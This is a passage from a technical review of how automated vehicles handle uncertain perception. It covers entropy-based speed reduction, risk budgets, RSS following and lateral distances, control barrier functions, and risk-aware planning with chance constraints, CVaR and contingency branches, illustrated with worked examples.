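which is 0 if the network is certain of one class and 2.81 bits if it considers all seven equally likely.

The software then set the speed in five steps, based on the entropy. Below 2.2, the car drove at the speed its planner had requested. Between 2.2 and 2.3 it drove at 90% of that speed, between 2.3 and 2.4 at 80%, and between 2.4 and 2.6 at 60%. At 2.6 or above, the software cut the throttle completely.

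The researchers tested the networks on 184 of their 919 ordinary images of the track. The random-set network classified 75.5% of them correctly, compared with 67.9% for a conventional network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one, which represents uncertainty about its own parameters. The researchers also kept 268 images of fallen cones, randomly placed cones or confusing turns out of training. The random-set network's entropy was clearly higher on these than on ordinary images.

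The car then drove on two tracks. On a regular track, it followed the planner's speed closely for about the first 35 seconds and slowed briefly as the turns became more complex. Later it slowed more strongly and almost stopped at times. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the entropy often exceeded 2.6 between about 15 and 45 seconds, and the car stayed well below the planner's speed for much of the run.

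The experiment shows that a network's uncertainty can control a real vehicle's speed in real time. It is harder to tell whether this made the car safer, because Manchingal and colleagues report speed traces but don't compare how often the car left the track or hit cones with and without the speed control. The near-stops on the regular track may have been false alarms.

The thresholds are also surprisingly high. An entropy of 2.2 bits is equivalent to an even choice among about 4.6 of the seven classes, so the car still drove at full speed when the network had hardly narrowed down the shape of the track. The whole graded response fell between 78% and 93% of the maximum entropy. For public roads, a manufacturer would have to derive such thresholds from error rates and braking distances.

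Another problem is that the entropy does not reflect how dangerous a mistake is. When the network misclassified a hard right turn as a medium one, the average entropy was 2.45, which would reduce the speed to 60%. When it misclassified a hard right turn as an easy left one, a worse mistake, the average was 2.31, which would reduce the speed only to 80%. Both averages may come from very few images, because the whole test set contained only 184.

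The classifier identified the shape of the track, while separate software located the cones, so a missed cone would not necessarily have raised the entropy. The researchers did not examine whether the classifier's errors repeated from frame to frame. If the errors did repeat, slowing down would have given the network more chances to make the same mistake.

### Setting speed from a risk budget

The stopping formula assumes that a stationary object is always just beyond the detection range. On a fenced motorway this is rarely true, so the car may be driving more slowly than necessary. On a residential street the assumption can be too optimistic, because a child may run out from between parked cars 15 m ahead. An alternative is to set an acceptable level of risk and derive the speed from it.

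Warg, Skoglund and colleagues (2020) provided the starting point in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*. Such a norm sets an acceptable frequency for each kind of loss, such as a near-accident or an injury. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025) point out in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* that a list of possible losses can be complete, because it can include a category for all others. This is an advantage over listing hazards, since nobody can list every hazard that a car might meet.

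In their approach, which they call precautionary safety, the software estimates the probability of each loss for a given way of driving. If the probability exceeds the norm, the software restricts the driving, for example by lowering the speed. The estimate accounts for how well the car currently perceives its surroundings, how often dangerous events occur on such roads and how others are likely to behave. It also includes rare events with severe consequences, such as an animal running in front of the car.

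In an example with invented numbers, a manufacturer accepts one serious injury from collisions with stationary objects in ten million hours of driving in fog. If the car meets such an object once in 10,000 hours, at most one encounter in 1,000 may end in a serious injury. At 80 km/h, the car must detect the object at 60 m, and the upper bound on the miss rate at that distance is 1.2%. If 30% of the resulting crashes cause a serious injury, up to 0.36% of encounters do, more than three times the permitted rate. At 64 km/h, detection at 40 m is enough, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.5%. If the lower speed also reduces the share of crashes that cause a serious injury to 15%, at most 0.075% of encounters do, which is within the permitted rate. On a road where stationary objects are ten times rarer, 80 km/h would also be acceptable.

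The result depends heavily on the assumed frequency of one object in 10,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that such objects are no more common than that, a fleet would need to drive about 30,000 hours in fog without meeting one. In earlier work on the highest safe speed, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues used statistical confidence limits on both the frequency of a dangerous event and perception failures. A new fleet would therefore start slowly, and its permitted speed could rise as it collected data.

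*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos et al., 2026) extended the method to several levels of injury and tested it in a simulation where a pedestrian unexpectedly steps into the road while another vehicle follows behind. Braking hard for the pedestrian can cause a rear-end collision, so the software has to weigh the two risks. Setting separate limits for different degrees of injury made the driving safer in the simulation. This is plausible, because a single limit on deaths would permit any number of minor rear-end collisions.

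A car could not yet rely on this method in fog. The 2025 paper lists what is still missing. The perception software must report statistically reliable uncertainties, and how to achieve this with machine learning remains an open research question. The method must also cover all the relevant losses at once. The full calculation would take too long in a moving car, so the car needs a faster approximation, and how to design one is also an open question. The simulations behind the estimates need supporting evidence too, and according to UN News (2026), the new UN rules set strict credibility criteria for virtual testing tools.

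Regulation No. 157 requires a lane-keeping system to stop for a stationary obstacle, however rare such obstacles are, so a risk budget could only lower the system's speed further. Under the new UN rules for driverless vehicles, a manufacturer could try to use a risk budget as part of its safety case.

### When slowing does not help

The safe speed depends on how far away the perception software can detect each kind of object. A car may detect other vehicles at 60 m but a dark wooden pallet only at 15 m, which would permit 80 km/h for the vehicles but only 36 km/h for the pallet. A speed based on the average range for all objects would be too fast to avoid the pallet. If the software never detects the pallet, slowing down only weakens the impact. The car has 62% less kinetic energy at 80 km/h than at 130 km/h.

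The formula also accounts only for what lies ahead. A pedestrian can step out from behind a parked van 20 m away, within a detection range of 60 m. To stop for this person, the car could drive at no more than 43 km/h, even in bright sunshine. The relevant distance is then the distance to the nearest place where someone could emerge, which the car has to get from a map or from its view of the van. At a junction, a low speed can even add risk, because the car spends longer in the path of traffic from the side. A 5 m long car needs 1.2 s to cross a 15 m wide junction at 60 km/h and 2.4 s at 30 km/h.

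The most difficult case is traffic from behind. In the fog scene, a driver following at 130 km/h sees the automated car at a distance of 60 m. If this driver reacts after 1.5 s and then brakes at 5 m/s², the gap shrinks by 40 m before the speeds match if the automated car is travelling at 80 km/h, but by 67 m if it is travelling at 60 km/h. On a dry road, the automated car can therefore avoid colliding with both an obstacle ahead and the driver behind if it travels at between 65 and 80 km/h. Slowing further to gain observation time would risk a collision from behind, unless the traffic had slowed too.

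On the wet road, no such range of speeds exists. The car must drive at 63 km/h or less to be able to stop for an obstacle, but at 76 km/h or more to avoid being hit by a following driver who can brake at only 3 m/s². Rear fog lamps and hazard lights help because drivers can see them from further away than the car itself. If they were visible at 90 m, the minimum safe speed for the driver behind would fall to 61 km/h, just below the limit for an obstacle ahead.

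## Widening following distance and safety margins

A car that has slowed for fog is usually still following another vehicle. It needs less room to do this than to stop for a stationary object, because the vehicle ahead also needs some distance to stop. How much less depends on that vehicle's speed and brakes and on the road's grip, all of which the car can only estimate. When the estimates get worse, the car can leave a longer gap.

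Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, published a widely used formula for the shortest safe gap. It belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that they developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The formula covers a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car keeps accelerating until its reaction time is over and then brakes less hard than the front car. The two cars do not collide if the gap is at least

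$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$. The rear car accelerates at no more than $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$, then brakes at no less than $b_r$. The front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's.

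If both cars drive at 80 km/h, with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_r$ = 5 m/s² and $b_f$ = 8 m/s², the rear car needs 65 m to stop and the front car 31 m, which gives a gap of 34 m.

If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, RSS requires the rear car to brake with at least $b_r$ after its reaction time, until the gap is long enough again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than $b_f$ and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step, and also showed that the rule is optimal within the model.

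### How perception errors shorten the gap

The proofs assume that the inputs to the formula are correct. Wheel sensors measure the car's own speed well, and its software sets the limit on acceleration. The other inputs depend at least partly on perception. The reaction time, for example, grows if the software needs more camera frames to confirm that the front car is braking. The table shows how far the following distance falls short if one input in the example is wrong.

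| Input | Value the car uses | True value | Missing distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current gap | 34 m | 31 m | 3 m |
| Front car's speed | 80 km/h | 76 km/h | 3 m |
| Front car's hardest braking | 8 m/s² | 9 m/s² | 3 m |
| Own braking on this road | 5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 13 m |
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 13 m |

If all five errors occurred together, the car would need a gap of 68 m and have only 31 m. However, errors in grip partly cancel when both cars are on the same surface. If both can brake only 80% as hard as the car assumed, the gap is only 6 m too short. But the cars may be on different surfaces, for example if the rear car brakes on a patch of ice that the front car has already passed. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, an analysis of RSS, describes conditions that change during hard braking as especially challenging.

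A car could avoid all these errors by assuming the worst for every input, but it would hold up traffic. In an extreme case described by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car that assumed the one in front could brake infinitely hard would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. In the example, the gap would grow from 34 m to 65 m. They suggest that regulators should set reasonable values for these assumptions, which could differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

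In fog, the front car could plausibly stop almost instantly by hitting a stationary lorry. The 34 m gap does not protect against this, because the front car would then decelerate much harder than $b_f$. A 65 m gap does, and a longer one adds no protection as long as the inputs are right.

### Four designs for a doubtful value

Groß and colleagues compared four ways of handling an uncertain input to the RSS formula. In their example, commercial vehicles drive in a platoon, a column with short, automatically controlled gaps. A neural network estimates the friction coefficient under the vehicle ahead, which is about 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.14 on glaze ice. The hardest braking the road allows is this coefficient times 9.81 m/s². As before, only an underestimate is dangerous.

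An *uncertainty supervisor* receives one friction value and the probability that it is too low. If this probability exceeds a fixed limit, the supervisor replaces the value with the worst case, a coefficient of 1.1. A *safety margin selector* receives the probability that each possible friction value is too low and picks the lowest value for which that probability is acceptable. Each design also has an adaptive version, in which the acceptable probability depends on the situation. In the study, the limit was one in a million, or one in 100,000 while a human driver supervised the vehicle.

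The supervisor in the study did not use the network's best estimate directly but added a fixed amount to it, the same in every situation. An invented example with an addition of 0.15 and a limit of one in a million shows how the two designs differ:

| Road | Best estimate | Standard deviation | Supervisor uses | Margin selector uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Wet | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.10 | 0.83 |

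The fixed addition is larger than necessary on the dry road but too small on the wet road. On the wet road, the true coefficient exceeds 0.79 with a probability of about one in 11,000, so the supervisor rejects that value and assumes 1.1, which implies more grip than on the dry road. The selector adds 4.75 standard deviations on both roads, which is just enough to meet the limit. On the wet road at 80 km/h, the selector's gap is 7 m shorter than the supervisor's.

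### The platooning simulation

Groß and colleagues estimated the average benefit in a simulation without real vehicles or a real neural network. Both vehicles drove at the same speed, between 60 and 80 km/h, in a platoon that had already formed. A driver supervised them half the time. The researchers assumed that the network's errors followed a normal distribution, with a standard deviation between 0.02 on a perfect road and 0.075 on glaze. All other inputs were either exact or worst-case values. They also assumed 300 dry days, 100 days of light rain, 60 of snow and 5 of heavy or freezing rain per year. These total 465 days, so they make sense only as relative weights.

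The table gives the average gap that each design required.

| Design | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| One error estimate for all situations | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

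The best design shortened the gap by 4.3 m at both reaction times. This is a 29% reduction at 0.1 s but only 13% at 0.8 s, because the slower reaction adds almost 19 m to every gap. A manufacturer whose software reacts slowly would shorten the gap more by speeding up its reactions than by improving its friction estimate.

Moving from the supervisor to the selector saved 2 m, whereas adapting the limit saved only about 0.3 m. Under a normal distribution, accepting ten times as many errors reduces the necessary addition by only half a standard deviation. The reason for accepting more errors is also weak. At 70 km/h, a vehicle covers 10.4 m in about half a second, which is less than the 0.8 s the study uses as a human-like reaction time, so a supervising driver could hardly prevent a collision at that distance. Groß and colleagues also note that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for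 road vehicles, forbids manufacturers from dividing driving situations so finely that the safety requirements become inappropriately lax.

The gain disappears if the friction estimate is too inaccurate. With a best estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the selector would have to add 0.48, which would put the result above the physical maximum of 1.1, so the vehicle would keep the worst-case gap. In the simulation, neither the supervisor nor the selector had any advantage in this case.

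The assumption that errors are normally distributed matters most for such small limits. To show from test data, with 99% confidence, that a friction value is too low in at most one case in a million, a manufacturer would need about 4.6 million independent samples without an error. The lowest bound in the traffic-sign study was 0.72%. Without this assumption, a real margin selector would have to add much more than 4.75 standard deviations or accept a much higher limit.

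In fog, the car is also uncertain about the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. If each input gets a fixed share of the acceptable error, part of that allowance goes unused whenever an input is more accurate than its share requires. Groß and colleagues therefore suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying a single selector to the resulting gap. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) similarly chooses RSS distances so that the probability of the true safe distance being longer stays below a risk threshold, and tests the method in simulated motorway merging. Combining the uncertainties correctly requires knowing how the errors are related, which Groß and colleagues leave as an open problem.

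### Staying safe in every credible world

A margin selector handles uncertainty about a numerical quantity, but a car can also be uncertain about what an object is or whether it is moving. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) extends RSS to such cases. The car works with a set of descriptions of its surroundings that are all credible at a chosen confidence level, and it may only take an action that satisfies the RSS rules in all of them.

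In many situations, perception uncertainty does not require the car to change how it drives. If the car cannot tell whether the vehicle in the next lane is a van or a small lorry, but the planned action is safe either way, it can continue. A monitor that reacted to the uncertainty alone would raise a false alarm. Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Assurance of ML-Based Perception* also distinguishes misperceptions that affect safety from those that do not.

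The method works poorly when an unlikely possibility is also dangerous. Suppose a car travels at 80 km/h and perceives an object 40 m ahead. The software assigns a probability of 97% to a car moving at the same speed and 3% to a broken-down vehicle. At a confidence level of 95%, the set of credible worlds contains only the moving car, and 40 m is enough. At 99%, it also contains the broken-down vehicle, for which the car would need 65 m, so the car must brake hard. A small change in the confidence level or the probability switches the response from no braking to emergency braking. Weighing the 3% against the drawbacks of braking would avoid this, but would mean giving up the requirement that the car be safe in every credible world.

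Each credible set must be larger in a busy scene. If a car perceives ten objects and each object's set has a 95% chance of containing its true state, all ten sets are right only about 60% of the time, assuming independent errors. To reach 95% for the whole scene, each set needs a probability of about 99.5%, so it must include less likely states. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* warns that covering the worst case in RSS can severely restrict a vehicle, and that in some situations no action is guaranteed to be safe.

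Salay and colleagues' method also requires calibrated probabilities. If a neural network assigns a 99.9% probability to a moving car when it is right only 95% of the time, the broken-down vehicle drops out of the set. Groß and colleagues criticise the proposal for not examining whether its assumptions are feasible or how much it slows a vehicle down. Later work also looks for less rigid rules. *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, adjusts the parameters of RSS to the perception risk and the scenario.

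### Barrier functions

RSS tells a car when to start braking. A control barrier function instead limits how quickly a car may use up its remaining safety margin. It is a function $h$ of the current situation that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the boundary. For following another car, $h$ could be the current gap minus the gap that RSS requires. At each control step, the car may only choose an action for which

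$$h_{\text{next}}-c\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the margin that the car may use up in one step, and $c$ is an extra allowance for errors. Software called a safety filter checks the planner's command against this condition. If the command fails, the filter replaces it with the closest one that passes.

With $\gamma$ = 0.1 and $c$ = 0, a car 10 m from the boundary may lose up to 1 m of that margin in the next step, while a car 2 m away may lose only 0.2 m. The car must therefore approach more slowly as it gets closer. Raising $c$ to 0.15 m lowers these limits to 0.85 m and 0.05 m, and a car 1 m away must gain 0.05 m. As a result, the car settles about 1.5 m ($c/\gamma$) further back. Even a small allowance for error can noticeably lengthen the gap.

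*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses this condition and requires $c$ to be at least as large as the amount by which errors in the car's model can worsen the result of a step. A fixed allowance must cover the worst conditions, so it is too large most of the time. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, note that cautious settings often slow a robot down, while aggressive ones can leave the filter without any permitted command. In *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a simulated cruise control avoids some of this caution by learning unknown motion parameters while driving, but this addresses errors in the vehicle model, not in perception.

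*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) points out that simply inserting bounds from conformal prediction into such a controller as $c$ does not preserve the safety guarantee. A new controller can bring a vehicle into situations that the test data did not contain. For instance, if the car now follows at 60 m, errors measured 34 m behind another car are weak evidence of how large its errors will be.

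### A margin that grows with uncertainty

Yun and Azizan (2026), in *ATOM-CBF*, let the margin change with the uncertainty of the perception network. Before deployment, they compare the network's errors with its uncertainty scores on calibration data and find the highest ratio of error to score, $\varphi$. During the drive, the margin is

$$\epsilon=\lVert\varphi\cdot\mathrm{Unc}(y)\rVert_2$$

where $\mathrm{Unc}(y)$ is the score for the current sensor reading $y$. The ratio has one entry for each estimated quantity, here the distance and direction of an obstacle, and the double bars combine the entries into one number. If the score doubles, the margin doubles too. The filter then permits only commands that would be safe even with an error of that size.

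They tested the method in simulation on a small racing car with lidar. Its network had been trained on round obstacles with a radius of up to 0.5 m, and was then tested on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. Each row below covers 1,000 runs.

| Obstacles and filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar circles, no margin | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar shapes, no margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
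| Unfamiliar shapes, margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar shapes, margin from an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

SCOD computes the score by comparing the network's sensitivity to a new input with its sensitivity to the training data. The ensemble, which scores by disagreement, was slightly better at recognising unfamiliar shapes but produced worse driving. The size of the margin depends on the score, and the ensemble's scores rose so sharply for unfamiliar shapes that the margin left the car unable to continue in two thirds of the runs.

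The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with a camera. The researchers trained its network on a ball in high-contrast scenes, then replaced the ball with a cube and washed out the picture to imitate dense fog. The robot collided in 97% of runs without a margin and in none with either margin. But it had no goal to reach, so the result does not show whether it could still do anything useful in the fog.

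Zero collisions is also limited evidence of safety. By the formula for test counts, zero in 1,000 runs supports a collision rate of at most 0.5% with 99% confidence, and zero in 100 runs at most 4.5%. The SCOD margins also often failed to cover the errors. The interval around the estimated distance contained the true distance in only 21% of cases, and the interval around the estimated direction contained the true direction in 54%. The car avoided the obstacles anyway, perhaps because it only had to steer clear of a circle around each one. In tighter traffic, margins that are wrong this often could lead to collisions.

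The calibration step is another weakness. Some calibration readings had a very low uncertainty score but a considerable error, which made the highest ratio of error to score extremely large. Yun and Azizan removed readings whose score was far from the average. When they kept nearly all the readings, the ratio for distance more than doubled, and the car got stuck in 71.7% of runs instead of 3.9%. Removing the outliers makes the car usable, but it also discards the errors the margin is meant to protect against, those the network makes when its uncertainty score is low.

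The method also assumes that the ratio of error to score in familiar conditions holds in unfamiliar ones. If fog doubles the score but increases the error fivefold, the margin is too small. Yun and Azizan state that the method depends on the uncertainty score to detect new inputs. Like a conformal margin, it does not help when the network misses an object altogether. They have not yet tested it on real hardware.

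### Room at the side

A car can pass a lorry safely with no gap in the direction of travel, as long as there is enough room between them at the side. RSS therefore treats a situation as dangerous only if both distances are too short. For the lateral distance, it assumes that both vehicles drift towards each other during the reaction time and then correct. If vehicle $i$ moves towards the other at speed $v_i$, accelerates sideways by at most $a$ and then slows its drift by at least $b$, it covers

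$$s_i=v_i\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_i+a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

The safe lateral distance is $s_1+s_2$ plus a small remainder for the normal wobble of a car in its lane.

With $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 0.2 m/s², $b$ = 0.8 m/s² and a remainder of 10 cm, two vehicles that drive straight need 16 cm between them. If the lorry drifts towards the car at 0.5 m/s, they need 63 cm. Lateral speed is hard to measure because the software has to derive it from small changes in position. In fog, the software may detect the drift late.

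An error in the lorry's estimated position adds to this. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) requires an action to be safe for every position within the error bounds. For obstacles, this is equivalent to enlarging them by the possible error. If the estimate may be off by 30 cm, the car treats the lorry as 30 cm wider on that side.

Lane width soon limits how far a car can widen its lateral margin. On a road with lanes 3.5 m wide, a car 1.9 m wide and a lorry 2.55 m wide are about 1.3 m apart if both drive in the middle of their lanes. If the lorry is drifting and the position error is 30 cm, the car needs a gap of 0.93 m and can stay where it is. If the error is 80 cm, it needs 1.43 m and has to move 15 cm away from the lorry. If there is a vehicle on its other side, the car may have no acceptable position beside the lorry, and then it has to drop back instead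 of overtaking.

If the car is already between two obstacles, as in a narrow roadworks section, the filter may bring it to a standstill. Van Dolderen's *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* describes the same problem for robots, which can get stuck in narrow passages even when a safe path exists. His filter adjusts the margin to the confidence in the current position and to how strongly a position error would affect safety there. A position error along the lane hardly changes the distance to a wall beside it, so it needs little lateral margin.

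### When other drivers use the gap

As in the motorway example, other drivers may move into a longer gap. Under RSS, a driver cutting in from the next lane must stop moving sideways if the lateral distance becomes unsafe. If the driver continues, they are responsible for the cut-in, but the automated car must still brake or steer away if it can do so without causing another collision.

Suppose an automated car travelling at 80 km/h widens its following gap from 34 m to 68 m because its perception is poor. A car 4.5 m long then moves into the middle of the gap, leaving 32 m in front of the automated car. To restore the 68 m gap, the automated car has to drop back 36 m, which takes 18 seconds if it drives 2 m/s more slowly than the traffic.

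If three drivers per minute cut in, the automated car is below its intended gap for 54 of every 60 seconds and averages about 6.5 km/h slower than the traffic, which may prompt more drivers to overtake and cut in. The cut-in rate is an assumption, because actual rates depend on traffic density and drivers' habits. The experiments with adaptive margins do not settle how cut-ins affect a car that widens its gap, because Groß and colleagues left out vehicles that join or leave a platoon, and the obstacles in Yun and Azizan's tests stood still.

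The car can reduce the effect by promptly restoring only the first 34 m of its gap after a cut-in. It needs this basic gap even if all its estimates are right. The other 34 m cover possible errors, and the car can rebuild them slowly, without braking, when there is room. In the example, it is only 2 m short of the basic gap after the cut-in. However, the car then drives for a while with little protection against the errors that made it extend the gap. If cut-ins keep happening, it has the extra 34 m only for short periods and would do better to slow down or leave the lane with the most merging traffic.

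The car can also prepare before the other driver changes lanes. The planners Zheng and colleagues describe, which keep several courses of action open, would have a safe continuation ready whether that driver cuts in or stays in lane.

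## Planning with the uncertainty included

The speed limits and safety filters described so far correct a trajectory that the planner bases on the perception system's best estimate, for example by cutting the speed by 20% when the monitor raises a warning. These rules are easy to check, but they react the same way whatever the uncertainty is about. A planner that receives the uncertainty can weigh the risk against the drawbacks of each response. It can ignore a doubtful object in a lane the vehicle is about to leave, but brake early for the same object if the vehicle is staying in that lane.

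Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h detects a dark shape on the road 70 m ahead. The shape is either a wooden crate or a harmless patch of fresh tar. The software gives the crate a probability of 5%, and in 1.5 seconds the car will be close enough to tell which it is. Assume the car can brake at 5 m/s² with no reaction delay. The table compares three ways of driving during those 1.5 seconds. If the shape is tar, the car then accelerates back to 80 km/h at 1 m/s².

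| First 1.5 s | Speed after 1.5 s | If it is tar | If it is a crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 80 km/h | no time lost | hits it at 41 km/h |
| Brake at 1.7 m/s² | 71 km/h | 0.24 s lost | stops just in front of it |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 53 km/h | 1.5 s lost | stops 21 m in front of it |

Waiting for confirmation leads to the outcome in the first row, and braking for every doubtful object leads to the one in the third. The outcome in the second row is clearly the best, but to choose it the software needs information on what is doubtful, how far away it is and when the doubt will end. Three methods let a planner use this information.

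### Limiting the probability of a collision

A *chance constraint* lets the planner choose the fastest or most comfortable trajectory whose probability of collision stays below a limit $\varepsilon$. If $d_k$ is the true distance to an obstacle at time step $k$ and $d_{\min}$ the distance the car must keep, the constraint is

$$\Pr(d_k<d_{\min})\le\varepsilon$$

A computer cannot easily optimise over a probability, so planners convert it into an ordinary distance. If the error in the estimated distance $\hat d_k$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the constraint becomes

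$$\hat d_k\ \ge\ d_{\min}+z\,\sigma_k$$

where $z$ depends only on $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, $z$ is 3.09. If the distance to the crate has a standard deviation of 2 m, the car must plan to stop 6.2 m short of its estimated position. If fog doubles the standard deviation, the margin doubles to 12.4 m. The response is graded without any separate rule, because more uncertainty moves the stopping point closer to the car.

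When the uncertainty is about whether an object exists, a chance constraint switches as abruptly as the credible sets of Salay and colleagues. The planner must treat a crate as real if its probability of existing is just above the limit, and may ignore it if the probability is just below. In a review that covers planners for several possible futures, Zheng and colleagues mention a 2023 method that replaces this sudden switch with a smooth curve to make the planner less cautious. The constraint also doesn't account for severity, so a scrape at 5 km/h counts as much toward the limit as an equally likely crash at 80 km/h.

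### Weighing the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does take severity into account. It is the average loss in the worst share $\beta$ of cases, for instance the worst 1%. For a loss $L$, a planner can calculate it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L)=\min_t\left\{t+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(L-t,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best $t$ is the loss that the car exceeds in a share $\beta$ of cases. The second term adds the average amount by which the loss exceeds $t$ in those cases.

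Suppose now that the software gives the crate a probability of only 0.01%. To compare delays with crashes, the planner needs a common unit. In this invented example, a crash at 41 km/h counts as 1,000 seconds of delay, and stopping for a real crate and driving around it delays the car by 20 seconds.

| First 1.5 s | Average loss | CVaR of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.10 s | 10 s |
| Brake at 1.7 m/s² | 0.24 s | 0.44 s |
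| Brake at 5 m/s² | 1.5 s | 1.7 s |

A planner that minimises average loss would continue, as would one with a chance constraint of 0.1%, but one that minimises CVaR would brake gently. The average-loss planner would continue whenever the probability of a crate is below about one in 4,000, while the CVaR planner would continue only below about one in 400,000. CVaR here averages only the worst 1% of outcomes, which multiplies the weight of events rarer than 1% by 100.

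Researchers have mainly used conditional value at risk (CVaR) to handle uncertainty about other drivers' behaviour, such as merging and cut-ins, where a dangerous outcome is unlikely but severe. RACP, a 2025 planner, instead multiplies the probability of a collision by its severity. Both approaches need someone to assign a severity value to each possible crash, and how the vehicle brakes depends on those values.

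### Keeping a safe option open

*Contingency planning* calculates a separate continuation for each hypothesis, here one for the crate and one for the tar, and forces them to begin with the same stretch of driving. In simplified form, the planner solves

$$\min\ \sum_b w_b\,J(x^b,u^b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x^b_k\in\mathcal X^b_{\text{safe}},\qquad u^b_k=u^{b'}_k\ \text{ for } k<\tau$$

Each branch $b$ has its own positions and speeds $x^b$, commands $u^b$ and weight $w_b$, which can be the probability of its hypothesis. $J$ is the cost of driving that branch. The first condition requires every branch to be safe if its hypothesis is true. The second requires all branches to use the same commands until time $\tau$, when the car can tell the hypotheses apart. The car carries out only the first command, takes a new measurement and plans again.

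In the example, the car must stop within 70 m if the object is a crate and should lose as little time as possible if it is tar. Braking at 1.7 m/s² for 1.5 seconds is the mildest shared start that allows both. Adding the 6.2 m margin for distance error raises the required braking to 2.6 m/s², and the 12.4 m margin raises it to 3.6 m/s². A planner can therefore combine the methods, using branches to handle uncertainty about the object's identity and chance constraints to handle uncertainty about its position.

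The result depends strongly on $\tau$. If the car needed 2.5 seconds to identify the shape, it would have to brake at 2.8 m/s² and slow to 55 km/h. If it plans for 1.5 seconds and is still unsure by then, it must brake fully, with no distance to spare, for what may be tar. Zheng and colleagues point out that a fixed branching time can make a car too cautious or too slow to react, and that newer planners calculate it during the drive. The car may never resolve its doubt about an unfamiliar object, in which case the only safe shared plan is to stop or drive around it.

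Because a plan may cover only a few seconds, planners often also require each branch to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still behind the crate.

Most of this research deals with uncertainty about what other road users will do, but some of it applies to limited perception. In 2026, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova calculated every position that a hidden road user could reach and chose plans that always leave enough room to brake. According to Zheng and colleagues, this approach is less cautious than assuming that someone is always there.

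### Planning around predicted positions

With conformal prediction, a planner can obtain its margins from recorded errors, without assuming a normal distribution. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, did this for pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be at future time steps. The researchers compare such predictions with recorded walks and, for each number of steps ahead, find an error $C$ that the network rarely exceeds. The planner then has to satisfy

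$$\lVert x_\tau-\hat Y_\tau\rVert-d_{\text{safe}}\ \ge\ C_\tau$$

where $x_\tau$ is the car's planned position, $\hat Y_\tau$ a pedestrian's predicted position and $d_{\text{safe}}$ the distance the car should keep.

The guarantee has to hold for the whole drive, so to limit the total failure probability to $\delta$ over $T$ steps, the method allows only $\delta/T$ per step. The total can't exceed the sum of these, whether or not errors at different steps are related. With $\delta$ = 5% and $T$ = 30, each step gets 0.17%. The researchers had 1,500 calibration recordings, so the margin for each step was the second-largest error among them.

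In tests in the driving simulator CARLA, the planner drove a car across an intersection with four pedestrians, planning five seconds ahead and updating the plan twice a second. The car came closer to a pedestrian than the chosen safety distance in one of 100 runs, and the method permits five. By the formula for test counts, this result supports a failure rate of at most 6.5% with 99% confidence, so the test does not quite confirm the promised 5%.

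The experiment also departed from the theory in two ways. The researchers used the smallest margin they had found for each number of steps ahead, because the margins hardly changed over time. Because the simulated car moved differently from the planner's simple model of it, they let the planner violate the distance constraint at a penalty when it could find no other plan.

A more important limitation for a car in fog is that the method assumes the car knows each pedestrian's current and past positions, so the margins cover only uncertainty about what the pedestrian will do next. To cover position errors too, the manufacturer would have to calibrate the method with positions that the perception software reported in the same kind of weather.

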